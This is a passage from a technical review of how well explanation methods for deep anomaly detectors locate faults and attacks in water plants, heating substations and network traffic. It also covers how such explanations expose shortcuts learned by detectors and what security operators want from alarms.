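The main reason seems to be the input window. These detectors predict each reading from the 50 time steps before it, and the attribution methods divide the result among the readings in that window. If the first false reading sets off the alarm, the window contains only normal data, so the methods can't attribute the alarm to that reading. Ten steps later, 40 of the 50 steps are still normal. Raw error doesn't have this problem because it compares the newest reading with its prediction.

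The next table gives the CNN's average ranks by the time between the start of the attack and the alarm.

| Alarm after | Manipulations | Raw error | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 49 steps | 52 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| 50 to 99 steps | 10 | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
| 100 steps or more | 41 | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.096 |

Early alarms reduced attribution accuracy far more than late ones. Saliency maps and SHAP got worse after 100 steps, as expected if the fault had spread, but raw error and LEMNA performed best then. The middle group has only ten manipulations, so its figures are rough.

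Raw error also does badly on early alarms, which is odd. Some of these "early" alarms may have been after-effects of the previous attack. The attacks on the water systems came one after another in a single recording, and any score above the threshold during an attack counted as a detection.

Fung and colleagues then moved the window so that it began exactly when the attack did. They call this the "best-guess" timing.

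| Detector | Raw error, at alarm | Raw error, window aligned | LEMNA, at alarm | LEMNA, late alarms only | LEMNA, window aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.246 | 0.101 | 0.112 |
| GRU | 0.141 | 0.146 | 0.242 | 0.116 | 0.083 |
| LSTM | 0.171 | 0.177 | 0.236 | 0.115 | 0.107 |

LEMNA's average rank fell from about 0.24 to between 0.08 and 0.11, the best of any single method. Saliency maps and SHAP also improved, but only to about the same rank as raw error, so the paper's conclusion that attribution methods in general beat raw error with this timing is too broad.

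Operators do not know when an attack began, so they cannot align the window, but they may not need to. LEMNA already scored between 0.10 and 0.12 with the ordinary window for alarms that came at least 50 steps after the start. This suggests that the window needs to be filled with readings from the attack, which an operator could do by waiting 50 steps after the alarm. The evidence is indirect, because the late alarms belong to different attacks from the early ones. Waiting also gives the fault time to spread, but in a water plant that logs one reading a second, the wait would be less than a minute.

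With the aligned window, LEMNA did just as well on attacks the detector had missed. Its average rank for the CNN was 0.106 on missed attacks and 0.112 on detected ones, while the average rank for raw error went from 0.164 to 0.334. Fung and colleagues therefore suggest using attributions on stored data after an incident, when an engineer can try several start times.

### Valves, small changes and slow drifts

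How well the methods locate the cause also depends on the type of part. With the CNN and an aligned window, LEMNA had an average rank of 0.085 for sensors and 0.034 for actuators with a continuous setting. It did much worse on on/off actuators, such as a valve that is either open or shut, with an average rank of 0.291. The other methods also did badly on these, probably because they treat "open" and "shut" as two points on a continuous scale.

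Some of this gap may come from differences between the plants. The simulated plant supplied 33 of the 60 actuator manipulations, and its actuators are probably all continuous, whereas the on/off valves and pumps are in the water systems. LEMNA's average rank was 0.070 for manipulations of a single part and 0.252 for manipulations of several parts, but all 89 simulated cases involved a single part, so the plants may explain some of that difference too.

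Small manipulations are harder to locate than large ones. For LEMNA on the CNN, the correlation between the logarithm of a manipulation's size and its average rank was −0.54. Fung and colleagues point out that large manipulations are often obvious without any explanation, so the methods are better at locating the manipulations that operators need less help to find.

They also varied how the simulated sensor readings were manipulated. A sensor could jump to a constant false value, carry a constant offset, or drift steadily away from the truth. The comparison was fair for five sensors, where all three deep detectors caught every version. The CNN took an average of 200 seconds to detect the jump and 1,232 seconds to detect the drift. From the jump to the drift, LEMNA's average rank rose from 0.117 to 0.551, slightly worse than a random order, and the average rank for raw error rose from 0.075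 to 0.147.

Five sensors are too few for a firm conclusion, but this appendix result deserves more attention. Attackers may prefer sudden jumps, whereas drift is a common sensor fault even without an attacker. If the pattern holds elsewhere, LEMNA's advantage would disappear on ordinary sensor faults.

### Combining the methods

Because raw error works better for sensors and attribution methods for many actuators, Fung and colleagues combined them. They scaled the scores from raw error, saliency maps and LEMNA, and added them up:

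- for a sensor: raw error + saliency + LEMNA
- for an actuator: raw error + β × saliency + β × LEMNA

The combination beat each of its parts at most time steps, including after a real alarm, when the start time was unknown. It did best with β = 2.5, between 25 and 50 seconds after the alarm, which fits the idea that waiting helps.

β was chosen and tested on the same attacks, so the gain on a new plant could be smaller. The formula also favours actuators. If each method's score can reach 1, a sensor can total at most 3 and an actuator 6. Part of the gain may therefore come from moving every actuator up the list, which would help only in plants where actuators are often at fault. Still, the combination is probably the safest choice for now, because the methods it combines fail in different situations. Operators in a small survey expected lists of about this accuracy to be moderately useful.

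### Attacks on several parts at once

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA give each feature its own score, which may miss an attack that works through a combination of parts. Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, tried to fix this with a factorization machine, a model first used in recommendation systems. Like LIME, their method fits a simple model around the flagged input, but the model includes pairs of features:

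ŷ = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩xᵢxⱼ, with the second sum over all pairs i < j

The weight wᵢ is feature i's own effect. Each feature also has a vector vᵢ of ten numbers, and the dot product of two features' vectors gives the strength of their interaction. For 51 features, the vectors contain 510 numbers in total, while a separate weight for each pair would require 1,275. The method ranks features by the sum of each one's own weight and its total interaction with the others.

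The table gives results for an LSTM detector, averaged over the 50 steps after the alarm. This timing is realistic because it does not require knowing when the attack began.

| Method | SWaT, all attacks: average rank | SWaT, all attacks: ranked first | SWaT, several parts: average rank | WADI, one part: average rank | WADI, one part: ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorization machine | 0.341 | 7% | 0.154 | 0.123 | 53% |
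| SHAP | 0.291 | 6% | 0.189 | 0.154 | 71% |
| LEMNA | 0.302 | 6% | 0.201 | 0.117 | 70% |
| LIME | 0.359 | 0% | 0.171 | 0.366 | 0% |

Avdalović and colleagues emphasise that their method beat SHAP and LEMNA by about 20% on attacks that changed several parts. That comparison covers only the eight such attacks that the detector caught in SWaT, and plain LIME, which has no interaction terms, came second. Over all SWaT attacks, their method did worse than SHAP and LEMNA. If each of the 34 detected attacks counts equally, its average rank on the single-part attacks must have been about 0.40, not far from that of a random order.

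Accuracy depended much more on the plant than on the method. With the same type of detector, the feature SHAP ranked first was correct for 71% of the WADI attacks and 6% of the SWaT attacks. In SWaT, every method located attacks on several parts more easily than other attacks, which is the opposite of what Fung and colleagues found when they pooled three plants. Their result may therefore be due more to the simulated plant than to the number of parts attacked.

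### Newer results on SWaT

The conditional attribution method by Mishra and colleagues put 54% of the affected SWaT features in its top three. It also beat methods designed to trace causes, including AERCA, which scored 29%, and RCD and CIRCA, which never put an affected feature in the top three.

Mishra and colleagues also measured how early in the attack a correct feature enters the top three and for what share of the attack at least one stays there. Suppose an attack lasts 600 seconds, a correct feature appears after 60 seconds, and the top three includes one for half of the attack. The two numbers are then 0.9 and 0.5, and their harmonic mean is 0.64. On SWaT, both versions of conditional attribution scored 0.50, against 0.42 for ShaTS and 0.06 for kernel SHAP. This measure is closer than a single snapshot to what an operator sees, but it counts from the start of the attack, and the operator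 sees no list until the alarm.

Koistinen and colleagues built a detector that learns which devices influence each other and draws the strongest links when it raises an alarm. It caught 20 of SWaT's 41 attacks. The researchers judged that the alarm named the right place in 15 of these, which is 75% of the detected attacks and 37% of all attacks. They judged that the links were at least partly right in 12.

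Those figures are generous because an alarm counted as correct if it named either the attacked part or one that the attack directly affected, and an operator may need to know which of the two it named. The researchers judged this from the plant's documentation and from published maps of its causal links, and they say that they are not experts on the system.

They also found that a single long attack makes up more than 40% of SWaT's attack data. An autoencoder that caught only five attacks still had an F1 score of 0.72, against 0.77 for a version of their detector that caught 15. Mishra and colleagues average their scores for locating causes over time windows instead of attacks, so one long attack could also account for a large part of their result.

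### Heating substations and their service records

Deliberate attacks differ from ordinary breakdowns, so the heating-substation dataset that Roelofs and colleagues published in 2025 is valuable because it contains real faults. It covers 93 substations, which transfer heat from a district network to buildings, and 73 faults that customers reported and technicians confirmed and fixed. After leaving out cases that no detector could have caught early, they tested their autoencoders on 55 faults. The version they preferred detected 60% of these before the customer complained, on average 3.9 days earlier.

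They used ARCANA to look for the causes, but only in three worked cases:

| What the technicians found | Feature that ARCANA ranked first |
|---|---|
| Hot-water controller set to night mode | Temperature setpoint for hot water, which had dropped from 65 °C to 10 °C |
| Defective pressure regulator | Flow on the network side, which kept falling to zero |
| Faulty pump for charging the storage tank | Temperature at the top of the tank |

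The attributions point to the actual fault only in the first case. In the second, they point to a direct effect that an experienced engineer would recognise as typical of a failing regulator. In the third, the tank temperature received 55% of the importance, and the next feature was the setting of a control valve, which had probably opened because the controller was compensating for the weak pump. Roelofs and colleagues call all three results consistent with what the operators found, which is fair if the aim is to give useful hints. The water-plant tests require the list to contain the faulty part, and by that standard at least the last two results would probably fail.

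This detector also gives a fault time to spread, because it raises an alarm only after a run of at least 12 or 19 anomalous readings, depending on the manufacturer. At one reading every ten minutes, that takes two or three hours. ARCANA averages over the whole anomaly, so later effects can outweigh the first sign of the fault.

Three selected cases cannot establish a success rate, and the dataset would make one hard to estimate even with more cases. Roelofs and colleagues describe their fault labels as "expert estimates rather than ground truth", and the start of most faults is unknown. Faults that waste heat without making anyone cold may never be recorded.

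### What the labels leave out

SWaT's labels are more exact than service records, but they cover a narrow set of events. Most public attack data for control systems consist of large jumps to a constant value, according to Fung and colleagues. Under these labels, every feature except the manipulated one is also equally wrong, so a list that starts with the valve next to the attacked sensor gets no more credit for that choice than one that starts with an unrelated pump.

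Researchers who study failures in cloud software have larger collections of labelled causes because they can break their own test systems as often as they like. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) describes RCAEval, which has 735 failures of 11 types from three systems, each made up of many small programs that call one another. But a large benchmark can still be easy. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that simple rules matched or beat the most advanced methods on common benchmarks of this kind, as reported in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*.

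Another weakness is that the labels usually give only the cause, so a method can get credit for a lucky guess. In June 2026 Fang, Yang and colleagues released OpenRCA 2.0, with 500 failures and a label for each step between the cause and the visible symptom. They introduced each fault themselves and worked forwards to check its effects, which is more reliable than reasoning backwards from the symptoms. These labels could help distinguish an explanation that names an early effect from one that names something irrelevant.

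*What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026), an audit of three families of cloud benchmarks, adds that a pooled score does not show which systems a method leads on. The contrast between SWaT and WADI suggests that the same is true of water plants. But the cloud benchmarks test tools for finding causes in general, so they offer little direct evidence about explanations of deep anomaly detectors.

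### A test that would settle it

A convincing test would need a plant, or a very good simulator, in which researchers can cause faults on purpose. Besides attacks, they should include ordinary faults such as drifting and stuck sensors, leaks, blocked valves and worn pumps, at several sizes and in different operating states. For each fault, they would record the faulty part, when it began to fail and the order in which other parts reacted. For faults that no sensor measures directly, they would have to decide in advance which readings count as a useful lead.

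The detector would then run as in service, and the researchers would save each method's list at the alarm and at fixed delays afterwards, such as 30 seconds, one minute and five minutes. No method should receive the fault's true start time. Every comparison should include a list that ranks features by raw error and one in random order. The researchers should report results separately for each plant and each type of fault, and also report the faults that raised no alarm.

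Tests also need many more faults than most existing ones include. Researchers would need roughly 150 detected faults per method to reliably tell a method that is right 25% of the time from one that is right 40% of the time, or somewhat fewer if both methods explain the same faults. Comparing the two separately on drifting sensors, stuck valves and worn pumps would take about that many faults of each type.

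## Do explanations expose faults in the detector?

An explanation that leads an operator to the wrong pump may still help the engineer who maintains the detector. The engineer could use explanations to check before deployment whether the detector relies on a coincidental pattern in its training data.

Suppose someone left sensor 3 of the example machine unplugged while the plant recorded its training data, so that it always read 0. The detector learns that 0 is normal for this sensor. It also does well in tests on held-back data from the same weeks, because sensor 3 reads 0 there too. Once the sensor is plugged in, its healthy reading is 0.36 times the load. The detector counts that whole reading as error and raises false alarms whenever the load exceeds about 5.6. An engineer who had read the detector's limit for this sensor, "at most 2", would have known something was wrong, because a healthy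 sensor 3 reads 4.32 at load 12.

A model that gets the right answer for the wrong reason is called a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. The horse was reading its questioners' faces, and could not answer when it could not see them (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

### Wood grain, bottle rims and zipper edges

Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for such behaviour in three kinds of image detector: an autoencoder, a deep one-class network and a kernel density estimator, which scores an image by its distance from the training images. They used altered handwritten digits and the MVTec-AD photographs of manufacturing defects. Both datasets show which pixels are abnormal, so they could compare each detector's attributions with the real defect:

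Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

Detection accuracy is the AUC, and explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the attributions and the marked defect. A score near 1 means the detector identifies defective images from something other than the defect. The table lists one product for each detector, with an example of what the attributions highlighted.

| Detector | Product | Detection | Explanation | Clever Hans score | Real defect | Highlighted instead |
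|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Wood | 0.947 | 0.321 | 0.626 | Small holes | Stripes in the grain |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 0.950 | 0.259 | 0.691 | Dirt in the centre | Fine detail near the rim |
| One-class network | Zipper | 0.924 | 0.175 | 0.749 | Open teeth | Edge of the fabric |

Kauffmann and colleagues blame the design of the detectors more than the data. With thousands of pixels, an image is nearly the same distance from every training image, so the kernel density score comes close to measuring the distance from the average image. Any piece of wood differs from that average in its grain. The autoencoder could rebuild the dirt more easily than some of the normal detail around it. The one-class network used features from a network trained for another task, and those features probably miss some kinds of defect. More photographs would not necessarily fix these faults.

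A high Clever Hans score can also come from the attribution method. For an autoencoder, the study's method gives each pixel its raw squared error. In the stuck-sensor example, the raw errors of 3.24, 3.69 and 2.07 have a cosine similarity of 0.61 with the correct attribution, which is sensor 1 alone. If the detector caught every such fault, its Clever Hans score would be 0.39, about as high as the autoencoder's third-worst result on the digits. With Shapley values and the load-10 baseline, the same detector would score 0. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate by changing the suspicious part of the input and checking whether the detector fails.

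### Cleaner images and missed defects

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) took that step in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. They studied D2Neighbors, a detector that scores a photograph by its squared pixel-by-pixel distance from the most similar training photographs. Its F1 scores were above 0.9 on five MVTec-AD products, which they found surprisingly high for such a simple method.

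To see what a detector relied on, researchers converted each photograph into a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns and back before it reached the detector. This left the photograph, and therefore its score, unchanged, but let them divide the attribution among the patterns. Most of the score came from pixels in the real defect, but a noticeable part came from the background, mainly from its finest patterns, which are noise.

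They then changed the software that shrinks the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels. The old method left a lot of fine noise in the image, and the new one smooths it out. A factory might install such an update without much thought. They also tried a repair, blurring every photograph slightly before scoring it.

| Detector | F1, old resizing | F1, new resizing | With blur, old resizing | With blur, new resizing |
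|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

D2Neighbors missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, even though the images were better. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares small patches using a pre-trained network, also became less accurate.

A cleaner image can hide a defect, as an example with invented numbers shows. A photograph of this size has about 150,000 colour values. If noise adds 0.001 per value to the score, a normal photograph scores 150. If a defect adds another 0.1 per value across 1% of the values, the score rises to about 300, and a threshold of 250 catches the defect. Smoothing removes the noise from the new photograph but not from the stored training photographs, so noise now adds 75 instead of 150. The defective photograph then scores about 225, and the detector misses the defect.

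In this illustration, normal photographs would score only 75 after the change, so a new threshold of 150 would catch the defect again. Resetting the threshold could probably recover some of the measured loss too. Kauffmann and colleagues prefer to repair the detector itself, because otherwise someone has to readjust every system that uses its scores. Their blur worked well on these five products, but on others it might remove a hairline crack along with the noise.

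This is good evidence for the audit claim because the attribution suggested a specific weakness, a realistic change confirmed it, and the diagnosis led to the repair.

### Trustee's small trees

An engineer who looks at one heatmap at a time may never come across the faulty case. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, therefore built Trustee, which distils a whole model into a decision tree small enough for a network expert to check. It works as follows, with the settings they suggest as a starting point:

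1. Run the model on its training data and replace the true labels with the model's outputs.
2. Draw a random 30% of the data, train a tree on part of it, and test the tree on the rest.
3. Find the inputs on which the tree and the model disagree, and add them to the data again with the model's answers, so that later trees see them more often.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 fifty times, and keep the tree that matches the model best.
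5. Cut the tree down to the ten branches that cover the most inputs.
6. Repeat the whole procedure ten times, and keep the tree that agrees most often with the others.

Trustee did badly as a baseline in the fidelity tests described earlier, where it had only normal data to learn from, but Jacobs and colleagues gave it attacks as well. Most of the models they audited were classifiers trained with labels, which could learn shortcuts that separate attacks from normal traffic. A detector trained only on normal data cannot learn such shortcuts because it sees no attacks during training.

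One of these models was a neural network that separated VPN traffic (encrypted connections through a private tunnel) from other traffic almost perfectly, using the first 784 bytes of each session. A tree with three splits reproduced all of its decisions. The first split was on byte 49, which gives the transport protocol in most VPN recordings but is part of a machine's hardware address in the other recordings. This byte's meaning differs because about 90% of the VPN recordings lack a header that all the others have, which shifts every later byte. The network could therefore do well by recognising the recording format, without learning anything about VPNs.

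Another case concerned Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending back part of its memory. A random forest trained on CIC-IDS2017 scored a perfect F1 on this attack, although the test split held only three examples. Trustee's tree and a follow-up analysis showed that the recorded attacks had unusually large replies and very long total gaps between packets, because the attacker never closed the connection. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool, closing the connection after each successful reply, and the forest missed all of them.

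The third model, nPrintML, treats 4,480 individual bits of packet headers as features and had an F1 of 0.999 on CIC-IDS2017. Its tree relied mainly on the time-to-live field, a counter that starts at a value set by the operating system and drops at every router. In this dataset the attacks came from outside the network and the normal traffic from inside, so the counter's value helped distinguish them. On traffic from a university campus, the average F1 was 0.28, and the model recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service connections.

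In January 2025, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, extended the count to nine models from eight papers. They judged none of them credible and traced every fault to the training data. In what they call an informal survey, they had looked for papers with near-perfect results that they could reproduce, so the count does not show how common such faults are. They worked mainly on supervised problems and do not claim that their work carries over to unsupervised ones.

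Many of the results for extracted rules and for IDSForge also come from CIC-IDS2017. Those methods use different features and learn only from normal traffic, so they may not share nPrintML's shortcut. But a near-perfect score on this dataset is weak evidence that a detector will work elsewhere.

### Kitsune and a slower attack

One of the audited models, Kitsune, was an anomaly detector, so Jacobs and colleagues had Trustee imitate its anomaly score instead of a class label. They used 300,000 packets, split evenly between normal traffic and traffic from a Mirai attack. Mirai takes over cameras and other household devices and uses them to flood a target with traffic.

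A decision tree with two splits accounted for 94% of the variation in Kitsune's score. Both splits were on packet counts, one over about a minute and one over about a second and a half. During the recorded attack, the network carried roughly six times as many packets per second as before, so packet counts were enough to detect the attack. Jacobs and colleagues then made three versions of the recording with the attack packets spaced out to between 10 and 90 per second. As the rate fell, Kitsune's scores dropped into the range of normal traffic.

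They conclude that Kitsune cannot handle a realistic variation of this attack. But this is probably not the same kind of fault as the one in the VPN model. The training data did not include the attack, so Kitsune could not have learned a shortcut to it. It responded to a large rise in traffic, as an anomaly detector should, and a slower attack is less anomalous. The audit seems to have exposed a weakness in the test, because a recording of an attack that raises traffic so much cannot show whether Kitsune would detect a slower one. An operator would still want to know about this weakness before relying on Kitsune.

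There was already a sign of trouble before the explanation. Arp and colleagues had found that a simple boxplot method performed about as well as Kitsune on this recording, which is why Jacobs and colleagues examined it.

### Comparing rules with what experts know

GEAD was designed for deep anomaly detectors. In *Rules Refine the Riddle*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) use it to extract rules from detectors for network intrusions and for system logs, and propose three uses for the rules. The unplugged sensor can illustrate all three.

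- Comparing the detector's knowledge with an expert's. The engineer reads "sensor 3 at most 2" and knows that the machine does not behave like that.
- Finding where two detectors differ. If a second detector learned from data recorded after the repair, the limits for sensor 3 would disagree. Even someone who doesn't know the machine could see where to look, though not which detector was right.
- Combining the two kinds of knowledge. The engineer could replace the bad limit with the correct relation, that sensor 3 reads 0.45 times sensor 1, and keep the rest of the rules.

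Han and colleagues report case studies in which GEAD improves existing detection systems, and a deployment in a SCADA system, software that supervises power grids and other industrial plants. They present the deployment as a sign of the method's potential, not as evidence that it found faults the engineers had missed. Tsinghua University's *Research Team of INSC Wins Distinguished Artifact Award* (2024) lists the power company State Grid Shanghai among the partners. The award recognises code and data that others can use to reproduce the results, so it is a good reason to trust that the experiments can be rerun, but it gives little indication of how often an engineer would find a real fault.

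### What the reviewer has to know

Trustee's tree for the VPN model consists of limits on three numbered bytes. To see the fault, Jacobs and colleagues had to know the layout of packet headers and then discover that many recordings lacked a header. A reviewer without that knowledge would have seen three harmless-looking limits and a perfect fidelity score. Jacobs and colleagues accept that an expert has to do this work and that Trustee does not automate it.

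Even an expert can misjudge a strange rule. A tree with very few splits often means that the model found a shortcut, but it can also mean that the problem is easy. Willinger and colleagues add that a rule that first looks suspicious may prove, after careful study, to be valid and new to the experts. Reviewers who reject every surprising rule will learn nothing new from the detector, but accepting such rules too readily defeats the purpose of the audit. The safest course is to test the rule on new data, as Jacobs and colleagues did with Heartbleed.

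Jacobs and colleagues point out that one confirmed shortcut is enough to show that a model cannot be trusted, but that a model may still be untrustworthy when an audit finds none.

### Faults that a tree hides or invents

A surrogate that matches every decision can still give the wrong reasons, as Rudin argued. In the VPN audit, a clear case of this, Jacobs and colleagues altered bytes 43, 47 and 49 in the VPN samples to look like other traffic. If the network had used the tree's rules, it would have misclassified every VPN sample. They then altered longer ranges of bytes.

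| Bytes altered | Average F1 of the network |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Altering the three bytes used by the tree made no difference. The tree correctly showed that the network relied on headers but misidentified the bytes it needed, so masking those three bytes would not have fixed the problem.

The Heartbleed tree was misleading in a similar way. Its first split identified the attack by the size of the server's largest reply. The 1,000 new attacks had replies of about the same size, so by that rule the forest should have caught them. It missed them because their timing had changed. Jacobs and colleagues had noticed the timing only after they removed reply size from the data and extracted another tree.

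A tree can also hide a fault. Trustee would probably miss the unplugged sensor if it used only the training data, because a decision tree cannot split on a feature that never varies. A box with limits on every feature, like those Li and colleagues draw, would show the fault. Pruning can hide faults too. Jacobs and colleagues cut Trustee's full tree for the forest from 899 nodes to three branches, arguing that the rarely used branches mostly reflect overfitting and can be ignored. This is reasonable for a classifier with large classes, but in anomaly detection the rare cases may be the ones that matter.

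The extracted tree also depends partly on chance. When Jacobs and colleagues extracted the Heartbleed tree 50 times without the final selection step, most of the trees agreed closely, but a few matched the others on only about 80% of inputs. The selection step chooses the most typical tree, which avoids the worst outliers but does not help if all the trees share a mistake.

### From finding a shortcut to repairing it

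Removing the feature and retraining did not fix nPrintML. Jacobs and colleagues deleted the time-to-live bits and then other prominent features, one after another, until only the options field of one header was left. The F1 on CIC-IDS2017 was still 0.990, and the trees showed that the model was still separating the traffic by single bits. The data had thousands of features and so little variety that another shortcut was always available. Such a model needs better data, which are hard to get in network security because traffic recordings contain private information.

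In 2020, Kauffmann and colleagues suggested that detectors with weaknesses in their design could compensate for each other. They put the scores of their three image detectors on a common scale and averaged them. The attributions of the combined detector covered more of the real defects, and it balanced detection accuracy and Clever Hans score better than any of the three did alone. The one-class network still detected more defects on the test images than the combined detector, so an engineer who looked only at accuracy would have kept it.

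Correcting individual alarms is a weaker remedy. The feedback store that Han and colleagues added to DeepAID can suppress recurring false alarms, but it doesn't change the detector. It also doesn't catch attacks that the detector misses, because those raise no alarm for anyone to label. For the unplugged sensor, the plant would do better to record new training data with the sensor connected and retrain the detector.

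## Do explanations help operators?

Operators can seldom retrain the detector. They have to decide whether an alarm is real, what caused it and what to do about it, often while other alarms are waiting. Researchers commonly justify explanations by saying they would help with these decisions, but few have measured whether people decide better with an explanation.

### What happens after an alarm

Companies that monitor their networks send alarms to a security operations centre, which may be an in-house team or a contractor. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) describe the usual sequence in *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. Software collects low-level alerts from several tools, correlates and ranks them, and raises an alarm. Analysts then check whether the alarm is real, remove the threat and later reconstruct the attack.

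Checking alarms is tedious, and much of it depends on information that detectors don't have. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centres for *99% False Positives*. At one centre, analysts investigated a flood of unusual network traffic until they learned that the company had installed a new security tool without telling them. Another analyst learned to look up customers' working hours, because a Friday without traffic is normal for a company that closes on Fridays.

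Alahmadi and colleagues took the 99% in their paper's title from one analyst's estimate of how many alarms are false positives. They found that most of these false positives are "benign triggers", where the tool correctly finds what it looks for but the organisation has a legitimate reason to ignore it. For example, a tool may keep flagging an outdated version of Java that a company has decided to keep. An explanation that names the Java version is faithful, but the analyst already knows the company uses that version.

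Other false alarms would be easier to dismiss with a good explanation. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data from a database. An analyst who sees those words in a furniture order can close the alarm in seconds.

Analysts also review past alarms with customers and adjust the rules that produced too many false ones. For this they need a different kind of explanation, one that shows what hundreds of alarms have in common.

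People can also ignore real alarms. In 2013, a new malware detector at the US retailer Target flagged the software thieves were using to steal customers' card data. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the alarm.

Plants follow a similar cycle. *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer) divides the work into setting up detection, diagnosing and responding to alarms, and improving the alarm system afterwards. The number of plant alarms has grown enormously because computerised systems make them easy to add, according to *Advanced Methods for Alarm Monitoring and Alarm Flood Analysis* (Zhou, 2021). As a result, operators face nuisance alarms and alarm floods.

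Processing Magazine's *From alarm floods to actionable alerts* lists four things an operator should be able to learn from an alarm: what is abnormal, what to do about it, how quickly to do it and what will happen otherwise. For the stuck sensor, even a perfect attribution shows only what is abnormal.

### What practitioners ask for

For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners who work on protecting such systems. The practitioners often struggled with tasks that follow detection, such as diagnosing an alarm, so a more accurate detector alone would not solve their problem. AI-based detectors were uncommon in practice, partly because of limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology.

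Explanations might reduce distrust, but they cannot supply data that a plant never recorded. Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects that let practitioners see how a model works before they depend on it. *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (2026) warns that plant operators and maintenance technicians will switch off software the first time it gives them a false result they cannot explain.

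*Frontline responders* (Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 52 security professionals in two groups about indicators of compromise, the signs that an attacker has got into a system. In an office network, the sign might be an unusual login, but in a plant it may be a slight change in a sensor reading, which could equally come from a failing part or normal fluctuation. If a detector's explanation names the sensor, the operator still doesn't know which of these caused the change.

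All 32 people in the first group rated network traffic as a highly important source of evidence. They saw potential value in data from field devices, such as sensors and controllers, but these data are hard to collect and disappear quickly. Attributions for alarms in a plant usually point to these devices, so an operator may have trouble checking whether an attribution is right. The professionals also complained of poor security logs, too many alerts and weak communication between security and manufacturing teams.

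Of the 20 people in the second group, 95% wanted a human involved in detecting anomalies, and 60% thought human analysts were better at it than automated systems. They were judging their own profession, so the 60% is weak evidence that analysts are better, but it suggests that they would want to check an automated diagnosis before acting on it.

Security analysts also complain about tools that don't explain their alarms. Commercial detectors often attach only a one-sentence description to an alarm and don't reveal the logic behind it. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that they could not have "high respect" for such alarms. The analysts had more confidence in alarms from rules they had written themselves.

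That confidence may not apply to rules in general. Mink and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners and found that rules can be as hard to interpret as machine learning when they are complex or when somebody else wrote them. Nobody on an operator's team wrote the rules that a program extracted from a neural network, so those rules may help less than their readable form suggests.

Mink and colleagues also showed their participants four kinds of explanation. The table shows how many thought each kind would help and how many mentioned seeing it in a security tool.

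| Explanation | Thought it would help | Had come across it |
|---|---|---|
| The most important features | 15 | 3 |
| Similar past cases | 16 | 3 |
| The model's confidence | 14 | 7 |
| Relevant history of the file or address | 16 | 4 |

Most of this enthusiasm was therefore for tools the participants had not used. Two of the 18 thought none of the four would meet their needs.

Ten participants wanted to use explanations to check whether the model was working correctly, and nine wanted to use them to understand the security event. Mink and colleagues think existing methods are better for checking the model. To act on an event, practitioners also want to know who is attacking, how the event relates to earlier ones and which addresses or ports to block.

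A wrong suggested action could make matters worse. One participant added that suggested actions might conflict with the playbook, the list of steps an organisation has already approved for each type of event. Another worried that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm.

### Long lists, short lists and seven survey answers

For their 2024 study of attributions, Fung and colleagues also asked seven practitioners how useful an imperfect list of possibly manipulated sensors and actuators would be. They showed an example list from the SWaT water plant, ranked by attribution, and varied its length and its error rate, which is the share of attacks in which the list omits the manipulated component. The participants rated each combination from 1 ("not at all useful") to 5 ("extremely useful").

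| Features shown | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

A list of all 34 features, which can never leave out the right one, scored 2.43.

Accuracy seems to have mattered more to practitioners than the length of the list. Ratings mostly rise down each column as the lists get longer, but the error rate also falls. At the same error rate, a longer list usually did no better. With a 20% chance of missing the culprit, lists of two and ten features both scored 2.86. With a 10% chance, five features scored 4.14 and twenty only 3.14. Extra features seem to have helped mainly by making an omission less likely.

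Some participants may have rated each list relative to the others. This could have skewed the last comparison, because a 10% error rate was the lowest offered for five features but the middle one for twenty.

The score for the full list is also odd. The list is ordered by attribution, so an operator could stop after the first ten features, which would make it at least as useful as the ten-feature list. The participants may have assumed they would have to check every feature. If so, a tool could show ten features and let the operator ask for more.

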